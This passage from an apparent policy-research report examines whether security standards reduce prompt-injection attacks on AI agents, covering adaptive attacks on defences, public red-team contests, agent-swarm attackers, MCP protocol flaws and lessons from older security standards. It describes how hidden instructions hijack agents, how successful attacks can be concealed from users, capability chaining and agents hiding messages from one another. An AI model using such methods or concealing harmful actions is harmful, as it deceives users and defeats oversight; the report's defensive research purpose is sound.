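| DRIFT | Restricts actions, with a model as one of the judges | 2.6% | 6.4% |

With no defence, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time. The PIGuard detector cut that rate by nearly half, so it helped, but less than its perfect score against the fixed attack suggested. Progent, which checks each tool request against rules about permitted tools and arguments, cut the rate by 85%, to 7.7%. Progent lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed by at most seven percentage points, while PIGuard and ProtectAI each cut task completion by a quarter to a half. CaMeL gave the best protection overall, but it also reduced task completion the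 most on four of the five models.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent independently, using a small open model. Over three runs, it cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. Progent's designers had reported a larger fall, from 39.9% to 1.0%, with a different model. An adaptive attack that Narisetty and colleagues wrote by hand succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the fixed attacks, which probably reflects the weakness of the new attack more than the strength of Progent. They describe their work as one small data point and leave stronger attacks for later.

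Adaptive tests therefore support software-enforced least privilege better than they support filtering. But the evidence for least privilege comes mostly from tests that used small or older models and rules the researchers wrote carefully. A firm that adopts a standard might write looser rules.

### Two public competitions

Public contests attract far more attackers than a research team can. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, describes one that ran for a month from March 8, 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts against agents running on 22 models. The organisers built 44 simulated jobs, each with a policy that attackers tried to make the agent violate. AI systems judged the attempts, and staff from the UK and US government institutes reviewed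 appeals.

More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model violated every kind of policy at least once. Attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. About 3.4% of all attempts succeeded, a lower rate because it counts attempts rather than sessions.

The contest did not compare agents that followed a standard with agents that didn't, so it can't measure a standard's effect. It does show that telling a model about a policy is a poor way to enforce it. In one scenario, the organisers told a shopping assistant that its user was 14, which made buying a gun illegal, but attackers still got it to buy one. A shop's payment system could have refused the purchase without relying on the model.

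Gray Swan ran another contest in late 2025, with 13 leading models and CAISI taking part. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final message showed no sign of it. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

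Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A stranger who emails the office assistant would know much less. Participants also chose which models and scenarios to attack, so some models faced more skilled or persistent attackers than others.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, its final message also met the contest's concealment requirements about 53% of the time, compared with about 24% for Opus 4.5. A firm that counts attacks only when employees notice something odd in the assistant's replies could miss many successful ones.

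### Better models and better attackers

By mid-2026, the best models were much harder to fool with known attacks. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan test of prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a failure rate of about 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol against direct attacks written by OpenAI's automated attacker. Failure rates were higher when attacks came through tools or outside content, such as an email to the office assistant.

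Attackers can use better models too. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) built 100 scenarios in which an agent reads hostile text while doing a routine job. In one, the agent books a tutoring session and the text tries to make it record someone's blood pressure. The attacker's goals were not necessarily harmful, so a model couldn't protect itself just by recognising dangerous actions. Sixteen AI agents had up to 320 attempts per scenario to find an attack that worked, sharing notes and building on one another's best attempts.

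With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the models held out in the following numbers of scenarios:

| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted after 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted after all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 1 |

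Gemini 4 Argon was by far the most resistant model. When older Gemini models attacked it, it resisted 150 attempts in each of the 100 scenarios. A tester who had only those older models, or who followed a standard whose test attacks had not changed since 2025, would have concluded that it was secure.

The DeepMind team had switched off the defences that Google normally puts around its models, so these results don't describe a finished product. In a separate test with the defences on, a different attacker beat Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts. The attacker and scenarios also differed, so comparing the two results can't show how much the defences contributed. VentureBeat reports a cleaner comparison for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, in which safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

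Someone who wants to fool the office assistant could buy the same product, make these attempts on it privately and send the firm only the email that worked. The firm's logs would then show a single attack. Limiting how many messages a stranger can send would do little to stop this attacker, but it would still slow down one who had to experiment on the firm itself.

In 2025, researchers could get past most defences with automated search or human effort. Kurakin and colleagues report that by late 2026, attacks collected from the human contests succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They still recommend several layers of defence because their own automated attacker succeeded where the older attacks had failed.

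Testing is also moving from models to finished products. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a three-week Gray Swan contest with large prizes for attacks on agents in the harnesses their users run. If some of those products followed a published standard and others didn't, the results could allow a first rough comparison between the two groups, although the products would differ in many other ways.

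### Counting real incidents

Answering this directly would require comparing the rate of successful attacks per agent at firms that follow a standard with the rate at similar firms that don't. Kim and colleagues mention real cases in which attackers reached private code repositories, stole data through malicious documents and exploited web agents to get into bank accounts. They don't compare the victims with other firms or sort them by the standards they followed. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that their counts reflect what researchers have published and can't show how often attacks occur in practice.

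Raw counts can also mislead because popular software attracts more criminals and more people looking for flaws to report. Pirch and colleagues report that OpenClaw, the general-purpose assistant, had accumulated more than 100 publicly catalogued security flaws by May 2026, about six months after its release, and that five were critical. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal had also documented hundreds of malicious add-ons in February. OpenClaw is certainly risky to run carelessly, but it is also one of the most popular projects on GitHub, so a program with fewer known flaws isn't necessarily safer.

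Any comparison between firms would also need a common way of counting attacks. The US government's October practices exclude hijackings from their definition of a control incident, and insurers often pay for losses caused by agents under old policies that don't mention AI. A firm that follows a standard may also keep better logs and so discover attacks that a careless firm would miss, which could make the standard appear to increase attacks even if it prevents them.

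### What older security standards achieved

Older standards have been in use long enough to produce the kind of data that agent standards lack. Cyber Essentials, which the UK government launched in 2014, requires five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on user access and protection against malware. For the basic certificate, a firm answers questions about its own systems and an assessor reviews the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds technical tests.

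The government says that organisations with the five Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims than those without. Researchers at Lancaster University examined 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet with widely available tools, and judged that the controls would wholly or partly deal with nearly all of them.

But careful firms are more likely to get certified, and they would have made fewer claims anyway. If the firms that choose certification would have had a yearly claim rate of 1% without it, and have a rate of 0.4% with it, then certification reduced their claims by 60%, even though they made 92% fewer claims than uncertified firms. Small UK firms can also receive insurance along with the certificate, which affects who is insured and for how much. The true effect is probably large, because the controls match common attacks well, but we can't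 conclude that from the claims figure alone.

Since 2004, the payment card companies have had a common security standard, PCI DSS, for businesses that handle card data. Verizon, which investigates breaches and also sells compliance assessments, reported that none of the businesses whose card breaches it investigated between 2010 and 2016 were fully compliant when they were breached. If a third of all businesses that handle card data were compliant and compliance made no difference, the chance that ten breached businesses would all be non-compliant would be under 2%, and Verizon had investigated many more than ten.

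That finding is weaker than it looks, because investigators search a breached business for faults and will usually find one. If a standard requires a business to fix its vulnerabilities and monitor its network, almost any breach can count as proof of non-compliance. An assessor may reach a different conclusion before a breach. The US retailer Target was certified in September 2013, and within three months attackers had stolen about 40 million card numbers from it.

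Payment cards also show how attackers move to other targets. Britain introduced cards with chips and PINs in the mid-2000s, following another industry standard. Between 2004 and 2008, losses from card fraud in British shops fell by more than half, while losses from fraud by phone, post and internet more than doubled. Internet shopping was also growing quickly, so not all of the increase came from criminals who had given up on shops. Still, looking only at shop fraud would have overstated the total benefit.

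The most discouraging evidence comes from open-source software. OpenSSF Scorecard, a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation, automatically rates how well a project follows practices such as reviewing code and publishing a security policy. In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2023), Zahan and colleagues compared these scores with the number of vulnerabilities that outsiders had reported in JavaScript and Python packages, and found that packages with higher overall scores had more of them. The scores explained only 9% to 12% of the variation in reported vulnerabilities between packages.

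Code review probably doesn't make software less secure. Well-run projects tend to have more users and make it easier to report flaws. A project may also adopt better practices after someone finds a flaw. These explanations are plausible enough that the result shouldn't count against the practices, but they also mean that the opposite correlation wouldn't have proved that the practices work.

### How far the results carry over to agents

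Most Cyber Essentials controls work the same way every time. Once a firm patches a flaw, the old exploit fails no matter how many times an attacker tries it. A language model resists hostile text only with some probability, so the value of that resistance depends on how often attackers try.

Suppose a standard lowers the success rate of each hostile email from 5% to 1%, and that attempts are independent:

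| Attempts on a firm | Chance of at least one success, usual practice | Chance under the standard | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 80% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 76% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 36% |

The standard would be very useful against criminals who send one email to every firm they can find, and much less useful against somebody determined to rob a particular firm. Real attempts aren't independent, as the results for Claude Opus 4.5 showed, so the benefit might not fall quite so fast. But it would still fall, so a result for ordinary criminals, such as the Cyber Essentials claims figure, may not hold for patient attackers.

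Rules enforced outside the model are closer to a firewall or a software update. If the office assistant's mail tool refuses to send internal files to unknown addresses, the hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. The evidence from Cyber Essentials therefore supports least privilege for agents better than it supports training or filters. The rules still have to cover every route by which data can leave, including the image address that EchoLeak used, and be updated as the assistant's work changes.

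An attack on an agent can also spread faster than a conventional one. Dziemian and colleagues found that small variations on a single attack worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A standard might reduce losses for a year and then lose much of its effect once somebody publishes a new attack. Insurers could not foresee that from the previous year's claims, which is a good reason to combine loss data with fresh adaptive tests.

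Suppliers can also change the model behind an assistant, so a study of agents would have to record which version each firm was using during each attack.

### A study that could isolate the effect

Researchers could avoid many of these problems by introducing a standard at different firms at different times. Suppose 400 firms use the same office assistant and agree to adopt the standard. The supplier divides them at random into four groups and helps one group adopt it every three months. Careful firms can't choose to go first, so at any moment the firms that have adopted the standard should resemble those still waiting. The waiting firms keep their usual security, so they are the right baseline for measuring the standard's marginal effect.

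The researchers would compare how the two sets of firms changed:

*Effect* = (after − before, at adopting firms) − (after − before, at waiting firms)

If successful attacks fell from 50 to 15 a year at each firm that adopted the standard, a before-and-after comparison would suggest that the standard prevented 35 a year. But if better attackers raised the number from 50 to 60 over the same period at each firm that had not yet adopted it, the formula would give (15 − 50) − (60 − 50) = −45, so the standard would have prevented 45 attacks a year at each adopting firm.

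A study of data breach laws is a precedent for using staggered dates. At different times, US states passed laws requiring companies to tell people when their data had leaked. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used those differences to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6%. The states chose their own dates, so a study that assigned dates at random would provide stronger evidence.

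The researchers would have to define an incident before the study began and keep to that definition. They could count any occasion on which text from an outsider makes the assistant send, change or delete something without the user's permission, even if no one noticed or lost money. Every firm would install the same logging software at the start, including those still waiting to adopt the standard, so that adopting it didn't make attacks easier to find. The people reading the logs would not know which firms had adopted the standard.

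Real incidents may be too rare for a study of 400 firms to give a clear answer. If 2% of firms suffered a serious incident each year under usual practice and 1% did under the standard, researchers would need about 2,300 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could learn more from fewer firms by also hiring testers to attack a copy of each firm's assistant. If testers could break into 40% of the assistants under usual practice and 20% under the standard, about 80 firms in each group would be enough.

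The testers would have the same budget for every firm and would adapt their attacks to the defences they met. Nobody would tell them which firms had adopted the standard, because they might then try harder against firms they expected to be weak or most wanted to embarrass. They might still work out a firm's status when its assistant blocked a request. At the end, the researchers could ask them to guess which firms had adopted the standard and check whether they did better than chance.

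Firms that adopt a standard on paper may not follow it, so the main comparison should keep every firm in its assigned group, whether or not it complied. Dropping the firms that failed to comply would leave the careful ones and bring back the problem with the Cyber Essentials figure. The researchers should also record how much work each firm gives its assistant and how much the assistant completes, since an assistant that does very little can look secure.

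If attackers move from firms that adopt the standard to firms that haven't, comparing the two groups will overstate the standard's benefit. Suppose every firm starts with 50 successful attacks a year and half of the firms adopt the standard. Attacks fall to 10 at each of those firms, but rise to 70 at each of the others as attackers switch targets. The difference between the groups is 60, although the average across all firms has fallen by only 10. To detect this, researchers could have 20% of firms adopt the standard early in some industries and 80% in others. If firms still waiting suffered more attacks in the industries with many early adopters, attackers were probably moving to them.

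A supplier that hosts an assistant for thousands of customers is best placed to run such a study, because it controls when customers receive new security settings and can see what their agents do. It would have a stake in the result, so outside researchers should hold the list of which firms adopted the standard and when, and publish their analysis plan before they see the data.

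## Can a shared standard make matters worse?

A staggered trial might also find that firms lost more after adopting a standard. This could happen because they trusted their agents with more work, but a standard can also spread one flaw to many firms, approve parts that are dangerous when combined, give buyers false confidence, or set rules too early or too late.

### One flaw in many agents

When many agents use the same protocol, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can try it against all of them. Suppose 1,000 firms each write their own software to connect an assistant to its tools. Each firm has a 1% chance per year of losing $50,000 because attackers exploit a flaw in its software. In a typical year, about ten firms lose money this way, and total losses average $500,000.

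If all 1,000 firms share one connector with the same 1% chance, the average annual loss is still $500,000. But in 99 years out of 100 nobody loses anything, and in the other year the firms together lose $50 million. Careful review of the shared connector might cut the chance to 0.2% and the average annual loss to $100,000, but a bad year would still cost $50 million. Attackers would also search harder for a flaw that exposes 1,000 firms than for one that exposes a single firm.

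In *Bridging AI and Software Security*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) tested whether MCP itself makes agents easier to attack. They compared it with function calling, in which developers define the tools in each request to the model and the agent's own software runs them. MCP puts the tools on separate servers. They ran 3,250 attack scenarios on seven models, with both designs at their default settings. Another model judged the results, and its judgments largely matched those of human experts on a sample of 300.

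| Target of the attack | Success, function calling | Success, MCP |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 59% | 68% |
| The surrounding software | 88% | 57% |
| Overall | 73.5% | 62.6% |

MCP did better overall, but the overall figures are roughly the averages of the two rows above them, so they depend on the mix of attacks. If more than about 77% of attacks target the model, MCP does worse. The office assistant probably faces such a mix, since a stranger who can only send email can't intercept messages between the agent and its tools.

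Gasmi and colleagues conclude that standardising the protocol redistributes risk without eliminating it. They attribute MCP's advantage to its separate servers, which a private design could also use. Attacks that linked five steps succeeded 91–96% of the time across configurations. For simple attacks, the paper gives two conflicting sets of success rates, and MCP does worse in one and better in the other. The study also can't show how many firms a single attack would reach.

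*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) found that, across 847 scenarios, attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time through MCP and 26.4% when agents called equivalent tools directly. The two studies used different mixes of attacks, but both found that MCP made the model easier to hijack. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, attacks that hid instructions in material the agent read succeeded 31.2% of the time with direct calls and 47.8% through MCP. They used models from 2024 and MCP's first version, so the gap may be smaller now.

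They trace the problem to three gaps in that version of the specification. Servers declared their own capabilities and nothing verified them. A server could request text from the agent's model and label the request as if the user had written it. The specification also set no boundaries between servers, so one server's output could steer how the agent used another.

Such gaps affect every program that follows the specification, but they account for few of the flaws reported so far. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) confirmed 24 vulnerabilities in MCP software from public records up to February 2026. In 18, a program had failed to check its inputs properly, and only three involved gaps in the protocol. One of those three let a malicious web page reach an MCP server on the visitor's own computer, because the official TypeScript kit had no protection against it.

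These counts give little indication of how many users a mistake can affect. A mistake in an official kit can affect every program built with it, not just the users of one firm's server. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes such a case. The official kits start a tool's server by running a command on the same computer. If an application lets outsiders influence that command, they can run their own. OX Security did this on six live platforms and traced more than ten serious vulnerabilities to the same cause. It sells a product that looks for the problem, and its download figure counts copies of the software, not victims. Anthropic replied that the design was intentional and that checking the input was the developer's job.

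Developers can also repeat a mistake without sharing any code. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five organisations each built a server that fetched web addresses without checking where they led. An attacker who steered the agent could make such a server contact internal systems. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, the researcher who reported all five cases, had correctly predicted in May that unconnected teams would make this error. But the error is also common in ordinary web software, so the cases don't show that MCP made it more likely.

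### How fast does a fix spread?

Defenders of common components reply that experts can review one component thoroughly and fix it for everyone. Maloyan and Namiot's results give this some support. Their extension to MCP, which verifies servers' capabilities and asks the user before data passes between servers, cut the attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4% and typically added about 8 milliseconds to each message. Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026) reports a similar argument from OX's researchers that one change to the protocol could have reduced the risk in all the software that depended on it.

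Shared code can be repaired very quickly. Kale (2026) reports in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that all four main development kits supported MCP's July revision by the end of its first day. But developers still had to put the new kits into their products, and by November few client programs were known to support the revision.

Some shared code is never fixed. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes example servers that Anthropic published and their maintainers archived in May 2025. The security company Glow found four serious flaws in them. One lets an attacker run any command on the user's machine through a prompt injection. The packages that Glow counted have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025, partly because coding agents learned their names in training. In one session,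 an agent looked up a package, found that it was deprecated and installed it anyway. Glow had seen no attacks that used the flaws.

The repair argument is stronger for hosted models, because a supplier can change the model for every customer at once. But a bad change spreads just as fast. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

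Shared flaws are well documented in agents, but the risk of simultaneous losses at thousands of firms is still inferred from other software. The danger is greatest with protocols, their official kits and widely used models. Threat catalogues pose little of this danger because agents don't run them as software.

### Safe parts in an unsafe system

A certificate for one component can be accurate and still mislead a buyer about the system that contains it. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, submitted *NIST RFI Response* to the US government in March 2026. Mallah (2026) argues that certifying individual agents while ignoring how they behave together creates "a false sense of security".

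The simplest version needs only one agent. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, describe "capability chaining", in which an attacker combines tools that are harmless separately, so a tester who examined each tool alone would find nothing wrong. Their example is a tool that reads files and a tool that sends email, the same combination that lets the office assistant leak the price agreement.

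Maloyan and Namiot measured how connections between servers change the risk. When an attacker controlled the only server an agent used, attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time. When the attacker controlled one server out of five, the rate was 78.3%. This experiment included a hostile part, so it shows how far one compromise can spread, not that compliant parts combine badly. It also shows what containment costs:

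| Data passing between servers | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user agrees | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Forbidden | 8.7% | 61.8% |

The evidence is weaker for harm between agents with different owners. Mallah's example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents there invented a religion, hired people through unusual channels and created malware, none of which their designers had intended. This is good evidence that interacting agents can do unexpected things, but Mallah doesn't claim that these agents had passed a common security test, so it isn't a case of certified agents failing together.

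Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, claim that security is "non-compositional", meaning that safe agents can form an unsafe system. One reason they give is that agents could hide messages to one another in innocent-looking text. They say they are trying to anticipate threats that have not yet been widely observed.

Mallah's remedy is to test the whole system in a copy of the full production environment, with every tool connected and simulated hostile agents included. He also proposes an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models, tools and other components in an agent, with their versions and known flaws. The firm with the office assistant could do most of this testing by connecting a copy of the assistant to a dummy mailbox and file store and sending it hostile emails.

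A certifier that serves many firms would find it harder to check combinations of tools. An agent with ten tools has 45 pairs to check and one with 50 has 1,225, not counting longer sequences. A rule about where data can go, such as a ban on sending internal files outside the firm, can cover combinations that nobody tested, but it can't cover messages between a supplier's agent and a customer's agent, because neither firm controls both. Mallah says research on detecting unexpected coordination is at an early stage and has no validated method.

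Agents have been shown to leak data through combinations of tools, but the claim that compliant agents with different owners can cause harm still rests mostly on argument. Both problems weaken component certificates and protocol compliance tests more than they weaken standards that cover a complete deployment.

### Certificates that reassure too much

In March 2026, malware that steals login details got into LiteLLM, open-source software that connects programs to language models, through a component it depended on. Apostol reports in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* that LiteLLM held SOC 2 and ISO 27001 credentials obtained through the start-up Delve. Delve was already in a dispute about its practices. TechInformed reports that Delve denied issuing fake SOC 2 reports, said that independent auditors issue the final ones, and offered customers free re-audits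 and penetration tests.

Even a careful audit might have missed malware that arrived in somebody else's code. The case shows that a certified supplier can suffer a serious breach, which most security experts would already have accepted. To show that the certificates made matters worse, an investigator would have to find customers who took fewer precautions because of them.

A check can also pass vulnerable software because the flaw isn't on the check's list. Many firms scan their software for flaws listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenCode, a popular coding agent, that let a malicious MCP server run code on a developer's machine. The company behind OpenCode fixed it in September without a CVE entry or a public warning. A firm that had not updated could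 pass its scan and still be vulnerable.

Other certificates are accurate at the time of the test but soon go out of date. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes an MCP server at the security company Corelight that an administrator had set to run one fixed release. The launcher kept fetching newer versions of the packages that release depended on, so over five weeks the server ran with 15 different sets of packages under the same version number. At that rate, a certifier that tested the server once a quarter would see one set out of about 40. Most of the changes were probably harmless, but the certifier wouldn't know which ones were.

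Compliance work can also take time away from security work. Suppose the office assistant's firm has one engineer with 400 hours a year for security. Limiting the assistant's permissions would take 300 hours and prevent $80,000 of losses. If paperwork for a certificate takes 200 hours, she can finish only two-thirds of the permission work that year. If the benefit is proportional to the work done, the firm loses about $27,000 more because of the paperwork. The result would be different if the firm limited the permissions only because the auditor asked about them. We can't tell from LiteLLM's breach or OpenCode's patch how often compliance work displaces security work or prompts it, so for agents this part of the case rests on reasoning alone.

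Certifiers can reduce the other problems by giving each certificate a date and a narrow scope. The certificate would name the model, the harness, the tools and the exact packages, and it would lapse when any of them changed materially. Keeping the packages fixed is technically possible. Corelight froze five servers, started them 457 times over two weeks and found the same packages every time.

However, frozen software becomes outdated. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions available that day, and some of those packages mattered for security. Every night, Corelight's James Lagermann reviews the servers he maintains, and he updates them the next morning if he finds a vulnerability. To stay certified, such a server would need automatic retesting after each update, with new attacks as well as old ones, because developers can tune a product to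 a fixed test.

Out-of-date assurance is a documented problem for agent software. It is worst for certificates and management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, because buyers may take a well-run process as proof that the agent is secure.

### Too early and too late

Industry groups have warned the US government against setting rules too soon. Cybersecurity Dive quotes TechNet, which represents technology companies, as saying that premature mandates "could freeze security approaches in place" before anyone knows which work best. TechNet's members would have to follow the mandates, so it has a reason to prefer delay.

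The Technology Policy Institute doesn't oppose standards, but it argues that if NIST chose one design for agent identity, every other firm would have to build to it, and the firm whose design won would gain a lasting advantage. Making the standard voluntary might not help much if courts and buyers come to expect it anyway. The institute doesn't think any company is likely to capture the process at present, since the firms advising NIST work on many different parts of an agent.

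MCP's login rules came only after launch, and Dhamsania warns that servers from the protocol's first year probably rely on assumptions that later versions have abandoned. The rules also adopted dynamic client registration too early, and the maintainers have since deprecated it. MCP still lacks other protections. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, lists the lack of mandatory limits on how many requests a server accepts, so each developer has to invent a safeguard.

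Version numbers and notice periods make early mistakes easier to correct. MCP now gives developers 12 months' notice before it removes a feature. That lets them plan, but it also gives attackers another year to exploit any weak feature due for removal. A new version isn't safer in every respect. Kale argues that the July revision moved some security duties from the protocol to developers, who may not realise they now have them.

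TechNet would prefer standards that specify results, as it says aviation regulators do, and leave the design to the builder. A rule that no internal file may reach an outside address would hold up better after a change of protocol than a rule that requires a particular registration method. But it would depend on testers who keep looking for new ways to get files out.

Timing is a real problem for agent protocols, but the claim that government rules would freeze bad designs is still a prediction. Detailed protocols and reference architectures are the most vulnerable to early mistakes. Official guidance is slower and more likely to come too late, as may happen with the agent controls NIST plans for 2027.

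### Too many frameworks

Overlapping standards burden small firms the most, because much of the work is the same whatever the firm's size. Suppose three customers each ask the office assistant's firm to follow a different framework, and complying with each framework costs $30,000 a year. The $90,000 total exceeds the $80,000 of losses that good controls would prevent. If 60% of the requirements are the same and the firm can do that part once, the cost falls to $18,000 + 3 × $12,000 = $54,000, and compliance is worth paying for.

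Published mappings, which show where requirements match, are meant to make this possible. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026) does something similar for OWASP's list of the ten main MCP risks. It assigns each risk to the layer that can best address it: the server, a gateway in front of it, or the protocol. It also includes confidence ratings, based on whether the control works the same way every time or depends on a model's behaviour. A small firm that builds servers could use this to avoid spending money on risks it can't fix.

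Dhamsania describes another mapping, between the National Security Agency's guidance on MCP and the same OWASP list. Only two of the ten risks arise in the text an agent reads. The other eight, which include credentials and identity, concern the infrastructure around the agent.

Mapping every pair of the 16 frameworks that Nguyen and colleagues scored would take 120 mappings, whereas mapping each framework to a common catalogue such as SP 800-53 would take only 16. This is one advantage of extending NIST's existing documents, as most respondents to CAISI wanted.

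Many overlapping frameworks clearly exist for agents, but the claim that they burden small firms rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. In the Technology Policy Institute's review of more than 80 replies, only the trade group for app developers directly raised the effect on competition. Overlap is mainly a problem for management processes and certificates, which require records and audits. Mapping one framework to another saves money on these only if an auditor for one accepts evidence that the firm collected for the other.
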